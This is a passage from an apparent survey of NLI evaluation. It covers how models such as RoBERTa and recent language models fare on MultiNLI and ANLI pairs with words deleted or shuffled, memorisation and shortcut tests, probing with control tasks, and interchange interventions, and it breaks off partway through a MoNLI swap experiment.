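Some small recent models still score close to chance. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3%. Its accuracy rose to 54.9% when the researchers amplified the attention heads that help link a word like "who" to its verb.

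## Accuracy after words are removed or shuffled

Some researchers damaged ordinary MultiNLI pairs, for instance by deleting every noun or shuffling the words, rather than building new sentences as was done for HANS. If a model needs the meaning of both sentences to find the label, its accuracy on damaged pairs should fall to about chance, but it usually falls much less. This could be because the model ignores most of its input, or because the damaged pairs still contain enough information to predict the label.

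### Deleting whole classes of words

Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, used a program to tag each word in MultiNLI with its part of speech, and then deleted one class at a time. They did this to the training pairs, the test pairs or both, and fine-tuned BERT separately on each version of the training set. Deleting the nouns removes about 5.6 words from the average premise and 2.8 from the average hypothesis. BERT scored 83.7% on intact pairs. Its accuracies after the deletions were as follows:

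| Words deleted | From training pairs only | From test pairs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.1 |
| Pronouns | 83.3 | 82.0 | 82.7 |
| Determiners ("the", "no") | 83.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| Adjectives | 81.7 | 74.6 | 76.4 |
| Verbs | 81.4 | 74.0 | 76.3 |
| Adverbs | 80.2 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Nouns | 80.7 | 69.8 | 73.4 |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 71.1 | 52.9 | 61.3 |

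Deleting adverbs lowered accuracy more than deleting determiners, even though the training set has nearly twice as many determiners. One likely reason is that part-of-speech taggers label "not" and "never" as adverbs.

Deleting "not" can also change which label is correct. "I do not care" contradicts "I care", but "I do care" entails it. The researchers kept the original labels, so a model that correctly labeled the altered pair would be marked wrong.

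*How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (2022), by the same team, repeated the experiment with RoBERTa on eight tasks. Deleting the nouns from MultiNLI's test pairs lowered accuracy from 87.9% to 72.9%. When the nouns were also deleted from the training pairs, accuracy was 77.5%. The effect differed on other tasks. On CoLA, where the model classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, the correlation between its predictions and the correct answers fell from 0.64 to 0.18.

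RoBERTa was pretrained to predict missing words, so it might partly restore the sentences. The team tested this on a paraphrase dataset by hiding the first noun in each sentence. RoBERTa predicted the exact noun 34.1% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact, and 14.7% of the time when the other nouns were missing too. Exact recovery is uncommon, but it may not be necessary.

Some damaged pairs also keep part of their meaning. BERT correctly labelled the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a" as a contradiction. A person could do the same, because "not all" conflicts with "every single" whatever the missing noun was. The official label for the premise "The, or Where the?" and the hypothesis "The of saving" is entailment, but it is much harder to see how anyone could work that out. A high score on noun-free pairs can come from pairs like either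 of these.

### Shuffling the words

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, made 100 shuffled versions of each sentence pair, keeping all the words in both sentences but moving every word from its original position. One hypothesis became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats", and RoBERTa still labelled the pair as entailment.

Their best-known result is that, for 98.7% of MultiNLI pairs, RoBERTa gave the correct label to at least one of the 100 versions. This is weak evidence, because a program that guessed at random would almost certainly be right at least once (with probability 1 − (2/3)¹⁰⁰). Sinha and colleagues show that RoBERTa was confident in its answers, so it was not guessing in this way. Still, the average share of correctly labelled versions is more informative. The last column of the table combines the other figures into an approximate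 accuracy over all the shuffled pairs.

| Model | Intact pairs | Shuffled versions of pairs it got right | Shuffled versions of pairs it got wrong | All shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 90.6% | 70.7% | 38.3% | 67–68% |
| DistilBERT | 80.0% | 77.5% | 34.3% | 68–69% |
| BiLSTM | 66.2% | 80.0% | 35.1% | 62–65% |
| InferSent | 65.8% | 84.2% | 35.9% | 64–68% |

(The last column gives ranges because the third average leaves out pairs for which no shuffled version received the correct label.)

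RoBERTa beats InferSent by 25 points on intact pairs but by no more than a few points on shuffled ones, so nearly all of its advantage depends on word order. Shuffling the words lowers RoBERTa's accuracy by about 23 points and InferSent's by almost nothing. InferSent was also insensitive to most changes of word order in comparisons. Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that NLI models are "largely insensitive" to word order therefore describes InferSent much better than RoBERTa.

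Other studies reordered the words in only one of the two sentences. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, shuffled the hypothesis or sorted its words alphabetically, and RoBERTa kept its original answer for 79% of MultiNLI pairs. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tested six other classification tasks, two of which involve inference. In five of the six, models kept between 75% and 90% of their correct answers after the words of one sentence were shuffled.

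Pham and colleagues also swapped two random nouns, which leaves a sentence grammatical but often changes its meaning. On RTE, a small entailment dataset, models kept 86% of their correct answers. This could be the same weakness that HANS exposes, but the figure includes both swaps that changed the correct label and swaps that did not.

### People and the same damaged pairs

Sinha and colleagues chose 200 shuffled pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly and gave them to two experts in natural language inference. One expert labelled 58.1% correctly and the other 37.8%.

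A fairer comparison uses RoBERTa's average over all 100 shuffled versions. RoBERTa had labelled half of the 200 pairs correctly when they were intact and the other half incorrectly. Its average for such a mixture is (70.7 + 38.3)/2, or 54.5%, which is slightly below the better expert's score. The experts may have had easier versions than average, since RoBERTa had labelled those versions correctly. Even so, the comparison doesn't show that RoBERTa is much better than people at labelling shuffled pairs.

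Gupta and colleagues asked crowd workers a different question, whether single sentences were comprehensible. The workers judged 94% of shuffled sentences to be meaningless, compared with 8% of unshuffled ones. But the experts' scores suggest that people can still label a pair correctly when it contains a meaningless sentence. There is no comparable measurement for noun-free pairs. Talman and colleagues observed in 2021 that sentences without nouns make very little sense to people, but did not test how often people could label the pairs.

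### Training a model to notice the damage

Standard fine-tuning does not teach a model to treat shuffled sentences differently, because the training data contains none and the model must always choose one of three labels. Sinha and colleagues therefore fine-tuned RoBERTa with an extra objective that trained it to be as uncertain as possible about a shuffled copy of each training pair. The share of MultiNLI pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffled version fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, about what a model would get by giving every shuffled pair the same label. Accuracy on intact pairs was 90.5% without the extra objective and 90.8% with it.

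*Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) describes a similar method, which adds a fourth label for invalid input. Models trained this way on MultiNLI also became extremely sensitive to shuffling in a dataset they had not trained on. Training can therefore make these models more sensitive to word order, and MultiNLI accuracy doesn't show whether a model is sensitive to it.

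### A dataset written to defeat strong models

That other dataset was ANLI, which Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Adversarial NLI*. Each crowd worker received a premise and a label and had to write a hypothesis that a strong model would label wrongly. The worker saw the model's answer at once and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in each of the next two. Other people then checked the label, and only hypotheses that the model had labelled wrongly and that passed this check could enter the test set.

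The opposing model in the first round was BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. In the second and third rounds it was a group of RoBERTa models, also trained on data from the earlier rounds. The premises are passages of several sentences. They come from Wikipedia in the first two rounds, and the third round adds news, fiction and other sources. The three rounds together have 162,865 training pairs and 3,200 test pairs.

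This procedure works against the cues that give away the label in SNLI and MultiNLI. If a word like "never" leads the model to the right answer, the worker has to write something else. Nie and colleagues checked the result by training RoBERTa with and without the premises:

| Accuracy of RoBERTa, in per cent | SNLI | MultiNLI | ANLI 1 | ANLI 2 | ANLI 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 92.6 | 91.0 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
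| Hypothesis only | 71.4 | 60.2 | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| Hypothesis only, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | 71.8 | 62.0 | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 |

The last row shows that the cues from SNLI and MultiNLI don't help on ANLI, where guessing would score 33%. But the row above it shows that ANLI has some cues of its own. In the second and third rounds, adding the premise raised RoBERTa's accuracy by less than three points.

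Talman and colleagues found in 2021 that removing or shuffling words reduced accuracy much more on ANLI than on MultiNLI. RoBERTa scored 43.7%, 36.0% and 32.4% on ANLI's three rounds with nouns removed, and 35.5%, 33.8% and 36.0% with words shuffled. They took the larger drop as evidence that ANLI is the better test of inference.

The comparison is not quite fair, however. An average premise in ANLI's first round contains about 24 nouns, compared with fewer than six in MultiNLI, so the same operation alters more words. RoBERTa's accuracy could also fall less before reaching chance in the later rounds, where it started only 11 to 16 points above chance.

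### Eight language models and a measure of retention

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated these experiments in November 2026 with eight large language models alongside fine-tuned encoders. The prompt contained a pair and asked for a one-word answer, without worked examples. To compare systems that start from different scores, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one retains:

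R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c).

Here s_pert is the score on damaged pairs, s_clean is the score on intact pairs and c is the score expected from guessing. R is 100 if the damage costs nothing and 0 if the score falls to chance. For example, their RoBERTa scored 87.8% on intact MultiNLI pairs and had an R of 72 without nouns. Chance is 33.3%, so its score without nouns was about

33.3 + 0.72 × (87.8 − 33.3) = 72.5%.

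(The measured score was 72.8%; the difference comes from rounding R.)

Language models need a further correction because many of them favour one answer when words are removed or shuffled. With nouns removed from the text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MultiNLI pairs. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore calculated the average score a model gave each answer across all pairs, subtracted that average from the answer's score on each pair, and then picked the answer with the highest result.

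Suppose a model's scores for one pair are −0.7 for neutral, −1.0 for entailment and −2.3 for contradiction, so its answer is "neutral". If its average scores for these labels are −0.5, −2.0 and −1.8, subtracting them gives −0.2, +1.0 and −0.5, and the answer becomes "entailment". The model scores "neutral" highest on almost every pair, but its lead over "entailment" is smaller than usual on this one.

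The correction raised DeepSeek's R from 22 to 49. It doesn't require the correct labels, but it requires the model's scores for the whole test set. A corrected R therefore measures how much information the scores contain about the labels, which is more than the model's answers alone contain.

The table gives uncorrected accuracy on intact pairs and R on damaged ones, with ANLI averaged over its three rounds. R is corrected for all the language models except Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, for which no scores were available.

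| System | MultiNLI, intact | R, no nouns | R, shuffled | ANLI, intact | R, no nouns | R, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72 | – | 56.1% | 24 | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 52 | 61.6% | 19 | 2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 52 | 51.4% | 14 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 46 | 75.2% | 29 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 46 | 71.4% | 26 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 42 | 57.7% | 25 | 21 |
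| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 32 | 55.6% | 25 | 18 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | – | 63.6% | 23 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 43 | – | 77.9% | 38 | – |

With nouns removed, all the systems that answer directly retain 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MultiNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size makes little difference. The two OLMo models differ by ten points on intact ANLI pairs but have nearly the same R on MultiNLI.

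Grok 4.7, the only model that reasons before it answers, retains about as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution because they tested it on only 400 items per task, so its R of 43 on MultiNLI could be off by about 13 points in either direction. They also write that every other system keeps at least twice as much on MultiNLI as on ANLI, but their own figures for Mistral Large 3 are 36 and 23. Grok may therefore differ less from the other systems than it appears to, and testing one reasoning model isn't enough to tell whether reasoning is the cause.

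The scores on intact pairs also give reason not to treat MultiNLI accuracy as a general measure of inference. Grok has the best ANLI score in the table, but on MultiNLI it does about as well as the best sentence encoder in the 2017 RepEval competition. OLMo 3 7B scores 17 points higher than Grok on MultiNLI but 26 points lower on ANLI. Some models score lower because they tend to favour one answer. Correcting for this would raise Muse Glimmer's score from 67.2% to about 82%.

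### Memorised pairs or shortcuts

MultiNLI has been public since 2017, so a language model might recognise a damaged pair from its training data and recall the label. Alternatively, words that survive the damage might give the label away. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of memorisation in three ways:

- **Hidden words.** They hid a word in each item and asked Qwen to supply it. When the word occurred nowhere else in the item, Qwen was right 29% of the time on MultiNLI and between 27% and 34% on ANLI.
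- **Improbable words.** A model usually finds even the least predictable words of a familiar text fairly probable. By this measure, OLMo 3 32B was most familiar with the first two rounds of ANLI.
- **Exact matches.** OLMo's training text is public, so they searched an earlier version of it for runs of 13 words from the test items. They found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round and 21% of MultiNLI's, but only 1% to 4% of the long hypotheses from either dataset.

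OLMo's training data therefore probably includes many of the Wikipedia passages used in ANLI, but few complete test items. When words are removed or shuffled, OLMo retains much less of its accuracy on ANLI than on MultiNLI, the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity with the text made a model robust to these changes.

They also compared items whose premises appeared in the training text with items whose premises did not. Of 80 comparisons across models, datasets and kinds of damage, seven showed a difference whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, and these went in both directions. Chance alone would produce about four. This is good evidence that having a premise in the training text doesn't help, but weaker evidence about memorised labels, because a premise on its own contains no label.

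To test for shortcuts, they used a hypothesis-only classifier to separate easy items from hard ones, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. For OLMo 3 32B, accuracy fell less on easy MultiNLI items than on hard ones, by 7.5 points when the nouns were missing, 10.2 points when the words were shuffled and 18.1 points when there was no premise. OLMo 3 7B and Qwen showed the same pattern. When only nouns and verbs remained, accuracy fell 2.3 to 4.4 points more on easy items than on hard ones in all three models. That deletion removes "not", "no" and "never", which are among MultiNLI's strongest cues.

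The other five models did not show this pattern clearly. When nouns were removed, GPT-4o's accuracy fell 9.2 points more on easy items than on hard ones, the opposite of what the shortcut explanation predicts.

### 368 fresh items

Because nobody can be sure what a model was trained on, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also built 368 items that none of the eight models could have been trained on. The premises come from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses for 316 of the items. For 168 of these, they followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples, and for the other 148, the instructions ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The remaining 52 items pair sentences from earlier and later versions of the same article.

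Volunteers labelled the items, and the researchers kept only those where the volunteers' labels matched the intended label. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI scored 54.3% on MultiNLI itself, 65.5% on the MultiNLI-style items and 41.9% on the cue-free ones. The MultiNLI-style items therefore have stronger cues than MultiNLI, much like the hypotheses that GPT-4 wrote from SNLI's instructions.

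If models do well on damaged MultiNLI pairs because they have memorised them, they should do badly on damaged fresh items of both styles. If they rely on cues, they should retain more on the MultiNLI-style items. The last four columns below give R:

| Model | Intact, MultiNLI style | Intact, cue-free | No nouns, MultiNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MultiNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
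|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 97.3% | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4% | 98.0% | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2% | 94.6% | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8% | 98.0% | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 94.6% | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4% | 96.6% | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2% | 93.2% | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
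| Grok 4.7 | 98.2% | 93.9% | 50 | 42 | – | – |

When nouns were removed, all eight models retained more accuracy on the MultiNLI-style items than on the other items, and about as much as on MultiNLI itself. Memorisation can't explain this, because the items were new. When only nouns and verbs were kept, all seven models tested retained less accuracy on the MultiNLI-style items than on the others.

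With about 150 items in each style, the difference between two values of R has a standard error of roughly eight points, so DeepSeek's four-point gap when nouns are removed means little on its own. The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be, because all the models answered the same items.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge several other limits. Most items had only one annotator, and no annotator was a native English speaker. The cue-free hypotheses are longer, so the two styles differ in more than their cues. The search for exact matches would miss paraphrased copies of test items. Each task had only one prompt.

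It is also uncertain whether the models use the function words as shortcuts. If a premise reads "The bridge opened in May" and the hypothesis "The bridge did not open in May", deleting "not" removes a possible shortcut, but it also removes the contradiction, so even a model that understood both sentences would get this item wrong. The reversal shows that function words carry much of the information about the label in MultiNLI-style items, whether a model uses them as shortcuts or understands them.

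The results without any premise are clearer on this point, because a hypothesis alone can't contradict anything. On MultiNLI, the six language models with corrected scores retained between 17% and 39% of their above-chance performance without the premise. Surprisingly, three of them retained more on ANLI. GPT-4o, for example, retained 37% on ANLI and 26% on MultiNLI. ANLI has fewer of the usual cues, but many of its hypotheses concern real people and places, so a model's training data may have included facts that show whether they are true.

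Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found a clearer case of such knowledge in BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions paired with evidence passages. Without the passages, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance on the yes/no questions, even though a classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the most common answer.

### Evidence about the model and about the test

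Accuracy on sentence pairs with words removed or shuffled is direct evidence about the test. RoBERTa scored 77.5% on MultiNLI when all nouns were removed from both its fine-tuning data and the test pairs. By Fano's inequality, the noun-free pairs therefore carry at least 0.59 bits of information about the label, regardless of how RoBERTa found the answers. For intact pairs, on which RoBERTa scored 87.9%, the lower bound is 0.93 bits. A model could therefore score 77.5% on MultiNLI without representing any nouns.

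RoBERTa may still use nouns when they are present, since a model can use different information on intact pairs than on damaged ones. Its accuracy falls by about 23 points on shuffled pairs, which is evidence that it normally uses word order, even though it can label many pairs correctly without it.

The results on the intact cue-free items support the same conclusion. All eight language models scored between 93% and 98% on them, so they can judge short, clear pairs without MultiNLI's familiar cues. These items are easier than MultiNLI's, since the researchers removed any on which a volunteer disagreed with the intended label.

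Changing a sentence pair can reveal more about a model when the change makes a different label correct, as when researchers rewrote SNLI premises or swapped the nouns in HANS. A model that keeps its old answer is then wrong. Most shuffled or noun-free pairs have no agreed correct label, so keeping the old answer is not clearly an error. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore treat their measurements as evidence about benchmarks at least as much as about models. They recommend reporting these measurements with a hypothesis-only score and, where possible, results on items written after the model's training data were collected.

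## Probes and interventions inside inference models

When researchers delete words or rewrite premises, they have to infer what happened inside a model from its answers. They can also examine its internal vectors directly, using probes or interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a sentence, such as the tense of its main verb, from the sentence's vector. In an intervention, researchers replace part of the model's internal state and measure how its answer changes. Probes reveal information that an accuracy score does not, but a model may never use that information, so researchers use interventions to test whether it does.

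### Ten properties of a sentence vector

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) designed ten probing tasks in *What you can cram into a single vector*. As in SentEval, they froze each encoder and trained only the probe. For each task, they trained the probe on the vectors of 100,000 sentences, mostly from novels, and tested it on another 10,000. The table gives the probes' percentage accuracy for three copies of a BiLSTM with max pooling, the design that InferSent uses. One copy had random weights, one was trained on SNLI and MultiNLI together, and one was trained to translate English into French.

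| Property | Most common class | Averaged word vectors | Untrained | NLI | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of sentence | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 71.7 | 80.1 |
| Which of 1,000 words it contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 87.3 | 58.3 |
| Depth of parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 41.6 | 51.7 |
| Top-level constituents | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 70.5 | 81.9 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped? | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 65.1 | 73.7 |
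| Tense of main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 89.5 |
| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 80.7 | 90.3 |
| Object singular or plural | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 80.3 | 89.1 |
| A noun or verb replaced? | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 62.1 | 73.2 |
| Two clauses swapped? | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 66.8 | 75.4 |

The untrained encoder beats the NLI-trained one on all ten probing tasks, so NLI training made all the properties they test harder to recover from the encoder's vectors. Yet it also made those vectors better for transfer, as it had for InferSent. The encoder's scores rose on ten of eleven transfer tasks and stayed level on the other.

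This is not a general law about NLI training. In a convolutional encoder, it raised nine of the ten probing scores, and in a BiLSTM that keeps only its last state, it raised six. But the three designs provide a direct test of the argument from accuracy, because their SNLI scores were so close:

| Encoder, trained on NLI | SNLI test | Which of 1,000 words | A noun or verb replaced? |
|---|---|---|---|
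| BiLSTM, max pooling | 85.3 | 87.3 | 62.1 |
| BiLSTM, last state | 84.0 | 47.3 | 53.3 |
| Convolutional network | 83.5 | 29.2 | 73.3 |

Encoders that differ by less than two points in SNLI accuracy differ by 58 points in how well a probe can tell which word a sentence contains. The convolutional network has the lowest SNLI score of the three, but its representations are the best for detecting a replaced word. The encoders may differ more in how they encode this information than in how much of it they contain, but SNLI scores do not reflect the difference in either case.

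High probing scores also need careful interpretation. Conneau and colleagues ensured that no main verb appeared in both the training and test sentences of the tense task, so a probe could not memorise verbs. But in 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb has the same tense as most of the other verbs. A probe can therefore score well by detecting the most common tense, without any information about which verb is the main one. A probe trained on averaged word vectors reaches 89.1% accuracy.

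### Properties that could not help

A probe that can read tense from an NLI encoder does not show that the encoder uses tense to label pairs. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested the link between the two by training encoders on the 69,652 MultiNLI training pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense can't help an encoder separate the three labels in these pairs because it never varies. They also trained encoders on a random sample of MultiNLI of the same size, and probed both sets of encoders for tense. They did the same for number, using pairs whose subjects are all singular and pairs whose objects are all singular.

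| Probing accuracy | Tense, varied | Tense, fixed | Subject, varied | Subject, fixed | Object, varied | Object, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| BiLSTM, mean pooling | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| BiLSTM, max pooling | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| BiLSTM, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

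Guessing would score 50%. Holding the property constant lowered the probe's accuracy by only 0.8 points on average, so nearly all of what the probes found was there for some reason other than its usefulness for the task.

Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the mean-pooling BiLSTM on all of MultiNLI with randomly initialized word vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy dropped from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, the encoder retained some information that the task did not require. With random word vectors, the probe scored 63.8% when tense varied in the encoder's training data and 63.1% when it did not.

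Encoders can record information that is irrelevant to the task they are trained on. Ravichander and colleagues showed this with an artificial task in which the "sentences" are strings of letters, and a premise entails a hypothesis if both begin with the same letter, a or b. They inserted a c at a random place in half of the strings. The c had nothing to do with the answer, but a probe could detect it from the vectors well above chance. Smaller encoders recorded less of it, which suggests that encoders keep irrelevant information when they have spare capacity.

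Ravichander and colleagues sorted the MultiNLI pairs by tense with an automatic parser. On the original probing sentences, this procedure agreed with the existing tense labels only 89.4% of the time, so some present-tense sentences were probably included by mistake. The experiment shows that a probe succeeds equally well whether or not the property was useful for the encoder's training task, but it does not prove that encoders trained on all of MultiNLI ignore tense.

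### Control tasks

Another worry is that the probe itself may have learned the task. A probe for parts of speech might learn that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb", much as one learns a list of vocabulary, even if the vector contains nothing about grammar. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) sets out their method in two steps: give every word in the vocabulary a random label, then relabel the whole text accordingly. "Walk" might become a "preposition" wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words, so its accuracy on them measures its capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang define

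selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes with similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging. High accuracy from a probe with low selectivity is weak evidence about the representation.

Selectivity also has problems. A control task gives each word one random label, so "love" must always be a noun or always a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the task unlike natural language, because the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probe that scored 94.3% on parts of speech and 74.5% on the random labels. Its selectivity of 19.8 points was the lowest of the probes compared, although another test in the same study suggested the opposite. Selectivity also fails when a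 task involves only a few words, such as "every", "some" and "no", because almost any probe can memorise their random labels and selectivity is then close to zero whatever the vectors contain.

Control tasks only partly answer Ravichander and colleagues. Their probing data already kept the key words of the training and test sentences apart, so memorised words can't account for their results. A control task helps to decide whether the information came from the vector or from the probe, but it can't show whether the model uses that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the standard baseline and treats a high value as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but a representation can encode a property in this sense without the model using it.

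### Models trained to resist a shortcut

The gap between what a model contains and what it uses is clearest in models that researchers have trained to avoid a shortcut. In one such method, debiased focal loss, a deliberately weak model first learns the shortcuts in the data. The main model then learns from each pair with the loss

−(1 − p_b)^γ × log p_m,

where p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the weak model and the main model give to the correct label. With γ = 2, a pair on which the weak model is 90% sure of the right answer gets a weight of 0.01, while a pair on which it gives the right answer only 20% gets 0.64. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs on which shortcuts fail.

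In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained BERT on MultiNLI with several debiasing methods and then probed its vectors for the cues behind two of the HANS shortcuts, lexical overlap and subsequence. They found that debiasing made the cues more accessible in the vectors, although one might expect it to remove them.

Besides accuracy, they measured compression, which is how much the vectors shorten a message. Sending the yes-or-no answers for 18,542 pairs takes 18,542 bits if the receiver has no other information. It takes fewer bits if the receiver has the vectors and trains a probe as the answers arrive. Compression is the first length divided by the second, so a compression of 3.2 means a message of about 5,800 bits, and 4.9 means about 3,800.

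| BERT model | Overlap, compression | Overlap, probe accuracy | HANS, non-entailed overlap pairs | Subsequence, compression | HANS, non-entailed subsequence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4% | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts, small weak model | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
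| Debiased focal loss, small weak model | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

All eight debiased models did better than ordinary BERT on these HANS pairs, and the probe detected word overlap more easily in all eight. Within the focal loss method, raising γ from 1 to 4 made the overlap even easier to detect. The answers of the last model in the table depend least on word overlap, but a researcher who relied on the probe alone would conclude that this model depends on it most.

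Easier extraction needn't be paradoxical, because a model that has learned to predict entailment more cautiously when two sentences share all their words must first detect that they do. Mendelson and Belinkov themselves say that easier extraction is not necessarily a bad trait.

The pattern is less regular than the title suggests. On SNLI, overlap was harder for a probe to read from two of the debiased models than from ordinary BERT, but both still improved on HANS. The correlation between a model's improvement and how easily a probe read the shortcut was positive in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, but each correlation rests on six to eight models, and none is statistically significant by itself at the 5% level. For negation words on MultiNLI, the correlation was slightly negative. The safest conclusion is that training a model not to act on a cue does not generally remove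 the cue from its vectors.

Fine-tuning on MultiNLI affected ordinary grammatical properties differently. Compression for tense, for example, fell from 3.05 in pretrained BERT to 2.38 after fine-tuning. The debiased models averaged 2.52, close to the ordinary fine-tuned model, so the extra information that debiasing exposed was mainly about the shortcuts.

### Replacing a state instead of reading it

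*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) uses a small network to show why a probe cannot show whether a model uses the information the probe finds. The network adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the middle unit, so the other two have no effect on it.

For the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe can read i + j, the sum of the first two numbers, perfectly from the first unit, which might suggest that the network computes this sum and then adds the third number. To test this, we can run the network on (4, 5, 6), where the first unit holds 9, and put that 9 into the first unit while the network processes (1, 2, 3). If the network used the first unit's value as i + j, the output would become 9 + 3 = 12. It remains 6 because no later computation uses the first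 unit.

Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. It requires a hypothesis about the algorithm the model follows, and the algorithm predicts a specific answer for every swap. The layer swaps between BERT models involved no such prediction. The experiment that amplified attention heads in Gemma 3 1B showed that the heads affect the answer, without identifying what they compute.

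### A word pair under negation

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, applied the method to inference. Their dataset, MoNLI, has 2,678 pairs. To make a pair, they took a sentence from SNLI and replaced one noun with a more general or more specific one. Each such replacement gives two items, since either sentence can be the premise:

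| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The three children are not holding plants. | The three children are not holding flowers. | entailment |
| The three children are not holding flowers. | The three children are not holding plants. | neutral |

Removing "not" would swap the two labels, because holding flowers implies holding plants. The noun is in the scope of "not" in 1,202 of the pairs and outside it in the other 1,476.

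BERT trained on SNLI scored 90.8% on SNLI and 94.4% on the plain MoNLI pairs, but 2.2% on the negated ones, where it consistently gave the answer that would be right without "not". Only 38 SNLI pairs have a negation in both sentences, so training on SNLI did little to discourage this error. Adding MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such pairs, to the training data left the results almost unchanged.

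The researchers then fine-tuned this BERT on some of the negated pairs and tested it on others with different nouns. Its accuracy on negated pairs rose 88 points to 90.0%, while its SNLI accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 90.5%.

Someone could solve MoNLI with a short algorithm:

1. Find the relation between the two nouns: is the premise's noun more specific or more general than the hypothesis's?
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse that relation.
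3. Answer "entailment" if the result is "more specific", and "neutral" otherwise.

Probes could not narrow down where, if anywhere, the fine-tuned BERT did something like this. Geiger and colleagues examined 36 vectors, those for the two nouns and for the special token that starts the input in each of BERT's twelve layers. A probe could read the relation between the nouns, with high selectivity, from 34 of them.

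A swap makes a sharper prediction. Take the first pair in the table, which BERT should label "entailment", and a second pair with "pugs" in the premise and "dogs" in the hypothesis, words from the study's own illustration. In the first pair the premise's noun is the more general; in the second it is the more specific. The experiment goes as follows:

1. Run BERT on the pugs pair and save the vector that the third layer computes for "dogs".
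2. Run BERT on the plants pair, but after the third layer replace the vector for "flowers" with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining nine layers finish, and record the answer.

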